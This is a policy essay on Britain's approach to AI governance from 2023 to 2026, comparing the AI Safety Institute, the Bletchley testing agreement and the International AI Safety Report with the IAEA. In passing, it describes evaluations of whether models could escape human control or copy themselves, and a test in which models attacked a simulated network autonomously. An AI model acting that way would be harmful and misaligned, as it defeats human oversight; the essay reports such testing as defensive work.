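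Sunak limited the international element to science. He proposed a "truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations attending the summit, to publish a report on the state of AI science. The idea was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Of the international models discussed that spring, the government had borrowed from the one whose members have the fewest obligations.

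He also said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and gave two reasons. The first was a point of principle, that the government believed in innovation and would "always" presume in favour of encouraging it. The second was practical, as he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Better testing would eventually remove the second objection but not the first, which gave reason to doubt that the institute would be the first stage of a regulator.

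Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published the same day, concluded that the summit and the institute would not deliver "a new international regulatory framework" but could be important first steps. In June, the government had used the phrase "international framework" to describe what Sunak wanted from allies and companies.

### Bletchley: testing before rules

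Sunak claimed four results in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on 2 November: a joint statement on the risks, the scientific report, an agreement to test new models before release, and further summits. Every country present, including China, had agreed to the statement and the report. For the testing agreement, he spoke only of "like-minded governments and AI companies". This agreement, the result that most resembled inspection, therefore had the narrowest membership and relied on the "privileged access" that companies had chosen to give.

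South Korea and France would host the next two summits. Rotating the host was sensible, since other governments were more likely to stay involved if they took a turn, and it matched the comparison with COP that Sunak had been making since June. It also meant that even the summits would not be permanently based in Britain.

At his closing press conference, Sunak explained why the tests came without rules. Bloomberg reported him as saying that to regulate the technology and make sure it was safe, "we have to have the capability" to understand what the models could do and to test them. He thought "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but that for now it was better to move quickly without them, according to a news report carried by Newswav (2023).

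This has considerable merit. A regulator that cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one will either approve everything or obstruct everything, and few governments in 2023 had staff who could do the tests. An international inspectorate would have had the same problem on a larger scale, and would also have found it hard to get its members to agree on what counted as dangerous.

But the argument does not justify everything Sunak used it to defend. Parliament could have required companies to submit their most capable models for testing without first deciding which results were acceptable. Such a law would have needed only a definition of the models it covered, and it would have helped the government learn what it said it needed to know. Lack of understanding explains why Britain did not set safety limits in November 2023, but not why access to the models stayed voluntary. Access probably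 stayed voluntary because of the principle Sunak had stated a week earlier and his wish to keep the companies cooperating.

The government also set no date for moving from tests to rules. The new institute would test frontier models before and after their release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. But Camrose, the AI minister (named as Jonathan Berry by Bloomberg), said that ministers planned no AI legislation in the coming session of Parliament. With an election approaching and the Conservatives behind in the polls, that session could well have been the government's last, so Sunak's successors would probably have to write any binding requirements.

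## What Britain built instead: a testing institute and a scientific report

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. It set out an initial shared understanding of frontier AI and its risks, and assigned developers a particularly strong responsibility. The governments also committed to working together on the science, according to the ministerial statement *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023). The declaration created no organisation and imposed no legal duties on companies.

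The practical arrangements followed on 2 November. Their founding documents are better evidence of the government's intentions than speeches, because anyone setting up an institution has to decide what it may and may not do.

### A testing institute without a veto

The UK government set out the mandate of the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in a policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Ministers presented the paper to Parliament, but it was not a law and gave nobody new powers. AISI took over the research team of the Frontier AI Taskforce, kept Ian Hogarth as chair and remained part of DSIT. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, research AI safety, and help governments, companies and researchers exchange information.

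The early evaluations would examine whether a model could help criminals or people seeking weapons, what harm it might do to society, how well its safeguards withstood attack, and whether it might escape human control, including whether it could copy itself without human help. AISI would do some of the work of Altman's proposed licensing agency, but it could not grant or refuse licences.

The UK government wrote that AISI "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions about release. Its paper also defined evaluations in a way that ruled out a pass/fail test. This caution was partly scientific. Ministers admitted that tests might not reveal everything a model can do, so a certificate of safety from a new institute could easily have misled people. But a regulator can delay the release of a model that has shown a dangerous ability without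 certifying any other model as safe, and ministers did not give AISI that power either.

AISI's research was meant to be useful to regulators, including foreign ones. One suggested project was to develop ways to verify that companies complied with British or foreign rules. The government also expected AISI's evidence to "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance". Both a global inspectorate and governments that wanted only better advice would need reliable tests. Supporters of an inspectorate could therefore reasonably take encouragement from the phrase, but it is unclear from the wording which use ministers had in mind.

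Information exchange was to be voluntary. Ministers considered supporting one process for AI companies to disclose information about their systems to public safety bodies, and another for academics and the public to report harms. They noted that several of these ideas had parallels in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety. This is the paper's only reference to nuclear power, and it does not concern the IAEA or inspections.

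The institute's money was more secure than its access to models. The government promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, if AISI could show it still needed that much. But its evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". The companies' earlier promise of access covered only the taskforce, and ministers could say only that they would seek the same for AISI.

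At AISI's launch, the UK government presented it as a "global hub". The US AI Safety Institute and the government of Singapore agreed to work with it, and Japan and Canada welcomed it. Germany said only that it was "interestedly taking notice". AISI was a British public body, and none of these governments received a vote on its budget, its choice of tests or its leadership.

### The Bletchley testing agreement

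The testing agreement had more members but even less substance. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union and ten countries as participants: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China, India and Brazil attended the summit but are not on the list. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

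They "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments "plan", depending on their circumstances, to invest in their own testing capability. They also plan to share results with other countries where a model will be deployed, when this is safe and appropriate. The text sets no deadline, no minimum set of tests and no procedure for a company that declines to take part.

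The statement also gave each government the main role in ensuring that outsiders tested the models developed in its own country. Most of the companies were American, so on a literal reading the United States would take the lead on most of the important models. Britain could still act to protect its citizens from models used in Britain and collaborate with the United States, but the text did not entitle AISI to see an American model before its release.

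The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models. It also welcomes commitments from companies at the summit to work with the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on testing before deployment. The agreement does not clearly cover later iterations, and each company could decide for itself what was appropriate.

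A week later, the ministerial statement to Parliament described this as a joint agreement for frontier models "to be tested for safety both before and after they are rolled out", which sounds much firmer than what the companies had accepted. The UK government also claimed that the companies would no longer be solely responsible for determining the safety of frontier models. This was true of the testing, since governments would now do some of it, but AISI's mandate left every decision about release with the developer.

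According to the chair's summary of the Bletchley summit, several participants thought that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory basis "in due course". Others suggested that governments should presume certain models dangerous until proved safe, which would create "gates" that a model had to pass before deployment. Another proposal was for governments to test models early in training as well as when they were nearly finished.

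These proposals come much closer to licensing and inspection than anything the summit adopted. In November 2023 the participants agreed to return to them at later summits rather than reject them. The summary does not name who made the proposals, so it does not show whether Britain was among them. It does not mention an international agency.

### The scientific report

The third result was the "State of the Science" report, now called the International AI Safety Report. As host, Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Governments agreed to support the report at the summit, where the EU and 29 countries, including China, were represented, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The report would summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier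 AI without making policy or regulatory recommendations.

In February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the detailed rules. The UN and the countries that had attended the summit nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which was to meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts. Bengio chose the writers and had the final say on scope and wording. Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

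No government could therefore veto a finding, which must have made it easier to report quickly on a subject that was changing every few months. But a government that never had to approve the text can more easily ignore it.

Unlike the IPCC, which inspired Sunak, the report began as a commission from a single government. AISI housed the secretariat, and the British Crown owned the copyright in the first two versions. Britain did become home to a kind of international body, but one that reviewed research rather than regulating AI.

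The first full report came out on 29 January 2025, slightly later than planned, with contributions from 96 experts. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement by the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, describes them all as nominees of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. But under the February 2024 rules, governments nominated only the advisers, and Bengio appointed the writers. A team made up entirely of government nominees would have been much less independent.

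The panel was still in place in July 2025, when the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page listed its members. Australia, which had joined the testing agreement, was listed as "awaiting nomination".

The UN later created its own scientific panel. Its secretary-general convened an advisory body on AI in 2023, and in 2024 that body recommended a permanent panel and a global dialogue among governments. Member states accepted both proposals in the Global Digital Compact that year. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations over the terms. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) called the negotiations "arduous". A July draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited the panel's work to non-military AI. The UN adopted the resolution forming the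 panel in August 2025.

The panel produces annual reports and shorter thematic briefs, according to the United Nations. Bengio co-chaired its first report with the journalist Maria Ressa. That report also makes no policy recommendations, which Mila said was meant to keep the panel's work from becoming politicised.

Britain had its report under way within three months of Bletchley, while the UN took about two years to agree on a panel with much the same job. The UN panel has a stronger claim to speak for the world, because member states created it by resolution, whereas a single government commissioned the British report. But if governments took this long to agree on who should summarise the research, they would probably have taken far longer to agree on an agency with inspectors. Two years after Guterres proposed a watchdog, the UN had a scientific panel and a discussion forum, so his proposal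 had been scaled back in much the same way as Britain's.

### How much of the IAEA survived

The table compares the IAEA with the three British initiatives as their founding documents describe them.

| | IAEA | AISI | Testing agreement | Scientific report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty, in force since 1957 | Government decision, with no law behind it | Summit statement, not binding | Commission from the British government |
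| Members | 180 states in 2024 | None; it is part of the British state | Ten countries, the EU and ten named companies | No member states; about 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate advisers |
| Right of access | Yes, once a state has accepted safeguards | None; each company decides | None | None; the writers use existing research |
| Power to compel | The board can call on a state to correct a breach but cannot force it to | None | None | None |
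| Publication of findings | The board must tell members and the UN about breaches | AISI shares results "as appropriate" | Governments plan to share results where it is safe | Public report, with dissenting views noted |
| Response to a violation | Loss of assistance; referral to the UN Security Council | None | None | None |

Britain kept the technical part of the IAEA model most fully. AISI employs government experts who examine a potentially dangerous technology and may see confidential information as they do so. Like the IAEA's staff, they have to persuade the owners that their secrets are safe. Ministers hoped that AISI would become a "trusted intermediary" between companies that cannot easily share information with one another.

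Britain also kept a little of the IAEA's other task, spreading the benefits of a technology. At Bletchley, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. But the programme was not connected to testing. The IAEA's assistance is conditional on inspections, and nobody proposed the same condition for AI aid.

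Britain's arrangements lack the IAEA's legal and political parts. No state or company accepted a lasting duty to declare what it was building, and no board of governments can hear a complaint or vote on one. The IAEA also brings rivals into one organisation, whereas under Britain's arrangements China could nominate an adviser to the scientific report but had no part in the testing agreement. The countries best able to build dangerous systems could therefore read the same summary of the evidence without having to show each other any models.

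The table shows how much these bodies differ from the agency in the newspaper headlines. It does not show that Britain drafted plans for an inspectorate and then removed its powers, because the November documents would look much the same if ministers had never seriously considered one.

The smaller bodies also had an advantage in speed. AISI's first task was to have tests ready for the models companies expected to release in 2024, and it inherited a team that could start at once. A treaty could hardly have met that date, since the IAEA's took nine months to come into force after governments had agreed on the text. For a government worried about the next generation of models, it was sensible to build a national institute first. Speed justifies building the institute first, but it is a much less convincing reason for AISI still having no legal right of access three years later.

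### Testing by permission, 2024 to 2026

Other governments copied the institute. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, now have similar organisations, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an opinion article that rates AISI's work highly. Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in 2024 to link these institutes in an international network. According to the OECD's database of AI policies, AISI contributes to international safety standards through this network, the OECD, the G7 and the G20. Several of the institutes, including the American one, also use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Britain has mainly spread a method of testing, which other countries can adopt without giving London any authority over them.

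In early 2025 the Labour government, which had replaced the Conservatives the year before, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. The OECD describes this as broadening the institute's mandate to include AI-enabled cyberattacks and other hostile uses of AI. But both safety and security had been within its scope from the start, so the change was mostly in emphasis.

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. AISI is now closer to the centre of power than it was under Sunak. But successive British governments have renamed and moved it without needing any other country's consent, which no single member could do to the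 IAEA.

Companies have cooperated enough for AISI to do substantial work. It has evaluated models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, some before release and some after. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the pre-release tests found dozens of vulnerabilities. But in September 2026 it became clear that the cooperating developers had not submitted every important model in time.

Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to a group of American organisations. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

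Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official said that the companies were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It is not certain that the request is why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

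The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. But Narayan acknowledged the underlying weakness, saying that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

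The White House's request was compatible with the Bletchley testing agreement, which had given each government the main role in testing models developed in its own country. It also showed that Britain could not rely on the companies' promises, because their own government could ask them to stop cooperating. A British law requiring access might have helped, at least for companies that wanted to sell in Britain, but it would have put them in the middle of a dispute between two allies.

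A treaty would not have guaranteed access either, as the IAEA found in Iran, but the agency's board could at least refer Iran's breach to the UN Security Council. Anthropic had broken no rule by keeping its model at home, and de Zoete could do little more than tell a parliamentary committee about it.

When companies do cooperate, AISI can find out things the public would otherwise have to take on trust. On 1 December 2026 it published an evaluation of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in a simulated cyberattack on a fictional company's network. AISI had spent five months preparing the test, its hardest so far. Both models completed it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

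The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, so the result does not show that a member of the public could do the same. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because it suspected that the models could do more than it had seen. Governments and companies can use such a warning to strengthen their defences. OpenAI may also choose to act on it, but AISI cannot require it to.

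AISI's advice now influences the prime minister. In a letter published on 30 November 2026, its directors told Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained highly uncertain. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee that day and called for an agreement among the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

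Burnham wants the agreement, which he calls the "Manchester Compact", to have independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Britain will offer its expertise to other countries. These plans are closer to the ambitions reported in June 2023 than anything Sunak announced at Bletchley. But they include no new agency, and Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent without announcing a law requiring it.

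The domestic plans that Narayan set out in October did not fill that gap. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Even a duty to report serious incidents was only under consideration, and Polo warned that it might fall on the operators of essential services that suffered an attack rather than on the companies whose models caused it.

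## Diplomatic obstacles: what officials, allies and observers said

Britain never publicly asked other governments to join an AI authority in London, so none of them had to turn it down. Most of the evidence on diplomacy is predictions of how they would have reacted, plus a few things they did instead. Objections already raised in early June 2023 could have influenced Downing Street, but those that first appeared after Bletchley may only be convenient explanations.

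### Europe: French consent and the AI Act

A British official predicted that French consent to British leadership was "not going to happen". The IAEA's Statute could have taken effect without France, and a London authority modelled on the agency could have started on similar terms. Without France, though, it would probably have struggled to attract the rest of the European Union.

France's behaviour in the autumn suggests that any objection it had was to permanent British leadership, not to a British initiative. It joined the testing agreement and agreed to host a later summit. But President Emmanuel Macron did not come to Bletchley, where Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 leader to join Sunak, according to Bloomberg.

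Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament who was helping to steer the EU's AI Act through it, thought Britain had come late to the subject and warned against starting a race to host a new body. He had an interest in the matter, since the Act would gain influence if other countries copied it. But the warning was sensible, because a country that offers its capital as the seat of a global organisation invites others to offer theirs, and governments can spend a long time debating the location before they discuss the organisation's powers.

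The EU had a head start on Britain. As Sanchez-Graells wrote on Inforrm in June, the EU had begun the legislative process for its AI Act in 2021 and had nearly finished, while Britain had a white paper that its own data protection regulator had criticised. Japan had adopted a principles-based approach in 2019, so Britain's was not the only such alternative. He also saw a possible conflict of interest, because a government promoting British AI might want global standards that suited it.

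The EU also has a much larger market. Chatham House described the "Brussels effect", in which technology companies comply with the EU's strict rules so they can sell to its consumers. A "London effect" would at first have had to rely largely on Britain's ability to convene meetings and set an example.

The best reply came from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Rishi Sunak's gambit*, The Week's round-up of press comment from June. She found Sunak's talk of leading the way hard to read without cringing, but thought that leaving the EU could help Britain act as a referee. Britain could write rules quickly, she argued, while the EU's AI Act was still two years from taking effect and lobbying made an independent American regulator unlikely. She also saw Britain as a "temperate middle ground" between the EU and the US.

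Britain's freedom to move faster than Brussels would have been a good argument if its government had intended to write rules. It did not, so that freedom was worth little to other countries. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, confirmed to MPs on 8 November that the government did not intend to write rules, as recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

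European resistance also depended on what Britain was offering. Matt Clifford, who gave evidence alongside Mian, said the EU had chosen a different approach to the broad regulation of AI, but he saw "tight alignment" on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called for something like the IPCC, and Clifford was encouraged that she welcomed the scientific report. The EU could accept a British-led review of the evidence without giving up anything, whereas a British-based regulator would have competed with a law it had spent two years negotiating.

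### The United States: an ally with its own plans

On 7 June, before Sunak met Biden, AFP reported (via the Iraqi news agency INA) that Downing Street was "pushing uphill" because the United States was already talking directly to the EU about AI regulation. Those talks built on a pledge by the G7 leaders, including Sunak, so Britain had helped start a process that then continued without it. The US and EU had just launched three joint expert groups under a plan from December 2022, and Sanchez-Graells could not see what Britain would bring to them.

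AFP also quoted Leslie Vinjamuri, who ran Chatham House's US programme. She considered the US-UK relationship very strong on defence, security and China, but expected Biden to give little away on AI or trade as an election year approached. The next day Biden publicly looked to Britain to lead the effort that autumn, but he was endorsing a meeting, which committed the United States to almost nothing. As she had predicted, he gave little away on anything more specific, such as an agency or a seat in London.

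In broadcast interviews in Washington on 7 June, Sunak answered the charge that British influence was waning by citing his meeting with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as evidence that he was already leading. He told the BBC that, considering Britain's companies, investment and research, there was "no other democratic country that has that strength" apart from the United States, Bloomberg reported.

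It was a fair but limited point, and those companies soon promised the British taskforce access to their models. But two of the three were American and the third belonged to Google. Britain's AI industry had attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of the American figure, according to Stanford University numbers that Bloomberg cited. The company heads had come to Downing Street at Sunak's invitation, but that did not show that their own government would let a body in London supervise them.

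At Bletchley on 1 November, the day before Britain formally launched AISI, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an American institute. She told the summit that countries had to work together on global problems, but added that "we will compete as nations". Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech on American policy at a separate venue, where it would get more press attention.

Anand Menon, director of the research group UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit". He called the timing insensitive because Sunak was trying to show Britain was in the lead. Officials on both sides denied any tension. A British official said the two governments had planned for the announcement to coincide with the summit, and an American official said they had worked very closely. Sunak called the new institute "a very welcome development".

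A week later Clifford went further, calling Raimondo's remarks a "full-throated endorsement" of British leadership. He had been in weekly, then daily, contact with the White House and the Commerce Department, so he was well placed to know how the Americans had behaved. But he had also helped to organise the summit and was unlikely to tell a parliamentary committee that the most important guest had upstaged it.

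Both accounts may be true, since two governments can agree on the timing of an announcement even if one gains more from it. For the idea of a London authority, the decision itself matters much more than whether the two governments treated each other courteously. The Americans wanted their own officials to test American models, and two governments with their own testers had little need for a third body above them.

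Washington had also moved ahead of London on legal powers. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023), it required certain companies to tell the government about training runs and test results for models that could threaten national security. Britain was still relying on companies' promises. Its list of developers for the testing session also drew partly on the White House's work, since seven of the nine had already made voluntary safety commitments there. (Clifford's count of nine treats Google and DeepMind as one.) Britain added the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

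Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the parliamentary committee, was not convinced that Britain was leading. Harris had said that the American institute would give technical guidance to regulators. When Clark asked whether AISI would do the same, Mian replied that it was "probably slightly too early" to give a definitive answer. Clark suggested that Britain was already behind. Mian disagreed, at least on safety. Britain had a functioning team before the Americans, but the United States had more companies, more money and now some powers to demand information.

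### China: invited to talk, not to be tested

In June, remarks by Politico's sources and Javid hinted that China would be left out altogether. But in November, China attended the Bletchley summit and endorsed the declaration. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, thought Sunak had survived any controversy over the invitation, with some help from Musk, who called Chinese involvement "essential".

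After some confusion in the press, Clifford told the committee that China's minister had attended the second day of the summit. Ministers from all 28 countries met that day and agreed on the scientific report, while Sunak chaired a separate session on security for like-minded countries only. The organisers had always intended to hold the security session without China, Clifford said, and China had not walked away from the testing agreement or refused to sign it.

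Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute that had helped Britain prepare for the summit, wrote instead that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had all signed the commitment on testing before release. The British government's list of participants includes none of the four, and Clifford's testimony agrees with the list, so Cuéllar was almost certainly mistaken. The error matters because it makes an agreement among allies look much more like a global regime.

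Clifford gave two reasons for keeping China out of the testing session. The first was that it was "a jurisdictional issue", because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and western ones did not serve customers inside it. This reasoning works reasonably well for consumer protection but poorly for the risks he had described to the same committee, such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons, because a dangerous model can harm people in countries where nobody has bought it. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, also pointed out that the markets might not stay separate.

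Clifford's other, stronger reason was that Britain and China had "non-aligned systems" and no broad cooperation on security, so Chinese companies were unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime. Their standards might still converge with western ones, and he believed Chinese rules were already much stricter than anything in the West, though he said he was no expert on them. A British team testing whether an AI model can help with cyberattacks needs to draw on secrets that it would not share with Beijing, and China would presumably not share its own with London.

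Great powers can join a common agency even when they mistrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA in its first year, when they cooperated much less on security than Britain and China did in 2023. But the IAEA's founders intended it to include both sides, and no British minister proposed an AI agency of that kind.

China's position explains why Britain could not easily have led a true equivalent of the IAEA, but the United States, the EU, Japan and others could still have set up some kind of London authority without China. They already had the testing agreement and chose not to give it a staff or any powers.

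### Forums that already existed

When Britain announced the summit in June, critics complained that it added another process to a crowded field. In November, Clifford listed the others: the G7, a UN process, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and a line in a G20 communiqué. Mian thought the duplication was manageable because the same officials and ministers had worked on both the G7 process and the summit.

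The complaint about overlap applies more strongly to a permanent authority than to a two-day meeting, because an authority would have needed its own budget and membership. But none of the forums on Clifford's list inspected AI companies, so an agency that did would have added something new. Overlap is therefore a better argument against another discussion forum than against an AI equivalent of the IAEA.

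The UN was the most serious alternative. Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea of an AI watchdog like the IAEA on 12 June 2023, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). Sunak gave his "geographical home" speech the same day. Guterres said he would be "favourable" to an agency inspired by the IAEA and found the model "very interesting", according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. He added that only member states could create one. He could appoint an advisory body himself, and he planned to have it at work by the end of the year.

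A UN agency would have had a much better claim to include China than a body led from London. It might also have given China more influence than Britain and the United States wanted. Chatham House noted that Beijing was determined to have a greater say in the UN and other global bodies. Clifford objected that UN processes "traditionally take a long time", while he expected the next generation of models within months. The UN later took two years to set up a scientific panel, which suggests that he was right.

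Still, Guterres's statement suggests that the idea had some support abroad. A week and a half after the report in The Times, the head of the UN publicly endorsed the model that Downing Street was reportedly considering. Britain did not use his words at the Security Council in July, as a government determined to pursue the idea could have done.

Another version would have needed neither the UN nor China. Chatham House pointed to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which it said checks whether states' own rules meet international standards and certifies those that comply. A small group of countries could agree on minimum standards for AI and restrict trade in it with anyone outside the group. This would have suited a government that preferred like-minded partners, but Britain would have needed some domestic rules to certify.

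### The case for asking for less

Several people concluded that the Bletchley summit succeeded because Britain had set modest goals. Clifford told the committee that in the summer officials would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda, and that the summit's four main results were "at the upper end" of their hopes. Gill judged the results limited but close to the best that anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. Cuéllar called the summit a "major diplomatic breakthrough".

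China and the United States signed the same declaration partly because it required very little of them. Clifford said it had to stay "relatively high-level", and an obligation to admit inspectors would have made it harder to get both signatures. But nobody tested how much more the participants would have accepted, so a more demanding declaration might also have been signed. Clifford was also judging his own work, and people tend to remember their original aims as closer to what they achieved than they were.

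Gill thought other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's aspirations to leadership, and he saw little chance of Britain leading a regime that included both the United States and China. Menon worried that the summit would become "a triumph of style over substance" unless Britain handled the next stage well, and he wanted the country to begin regulating soon.

These judgments were made later, so they cannot explain why British government sources were already calling a new organisation unrealistic on 31 May. The American institute cannot explain it either, unless the British government knew of the plan much earlier than anyone has said. The objections that reporters and academics were raising in the first half of June are better explanations: Washington's separate talks with the EU, Britain's lack of influence after leaving the EU, and the EU's nearly finished law. All three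 were public knowledge at the time, and officials who had dealt with Washington or Brussels would have known about them before the newspapers did.

### Offers to host since 2025

China has since done what the newspapers said Britain was considering. On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai, according to Fudan University. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its list of founders does not include Britain, the United States or any EU member.

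Guterres attended the ceremony, although the organisation is independent of the UN, as Caixin Global (2026) noted. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says its purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance and to keep the development of AI healthy and orderly. This broad description does not mention inspection. Eight more countries joined within weeks, while the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a bulletin from a European standards project in China.

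China's success shows that a determined government can found an international AI organisation in one of its own cities in about a year, but China did so without the United States. Britain could hardly have done the same in 2023, because most of the companies it wanted to examine were American. A London authority without US participation would have had very few important models to inspect.

British ministers have talked about leadership again in 2026 but have not offered to host a new agency. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). This work did not require France to accept British leadership.

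In July the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, revived the nuclear comparison, but she called for an agreement between the powers rather than an IAEA in London. In an essay for Chatham House she argued that the world must not wait for AI's equivalent of Hiroshima before agreeing on controls, according to Shorouk News' *وزيرة خارجية بريطانيا تدعو إلى تنظيم عالمي للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which drew on the British agency PA Media. She saw clear parallels with the consensus on nuclear safety that Britain had helped to build after 1945, and thought the country well placed to lead again.

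One argument is that London already has its watchdog. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, presents AISI as the independent evaluator that American company heads say they want, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, against $10 million for its American counterpart. AISI's expertise is probably Britain's best claim to a central role, and a much better claim than Britain had in June 2023. But that expertise gives AISI no authority over anyone, as the White House's request to withhold models from it had just shown.

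Burnham is seeking an agreement through the G20 instead. He presented Britain that month as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026), and he now hopes to have his "Manchester Compact" signed at a summit in November 2027. His government wants this agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). In 2023 Sanchez-Graells advised the opposite order, because he thought Britain would not be credible abroad until it had effective protections of its own.

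American opposition is now much more explicit than it was under Biden. A White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). President Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (quoted in Associated Press, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

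British officials have adjusted their plans accordingly. Politico reported on 4 December, in an account relayed in Greek by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, that Britain would first seek technical standards that the companies could largely police themselves. It would then seek a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. One person familiar with the discussions compared the approach to a coalition of the willing. A Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

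Jonathan Black, Sunak's other representative for the Bletchley summit, told Politico that he expected something at a very high level from the G20 meeting in Miami in December, such as a speech by Burnham, with detailed negotiations to follow in 2027. Burnham had told MPs that week that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

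## Practical obstacles: what a comparison with nuclear inspection shows

Even if the United States, the European Union and China had all agreed to an AI authority in London, its inspectors would still have needed something to inspect and a way to tell whether a company had broken the rules. The IAEA has both, but its methods took decades to develop and are suited to nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh.

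### How nuclear safeguards work

A state first signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. By June 2025, 191 states had one in force, according to the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, obliges all but five of its members to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The exceptions are Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Each makes a "voluntary offer" instead, listing some of its facilities, and the agency picks the ones it will inspect (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022).

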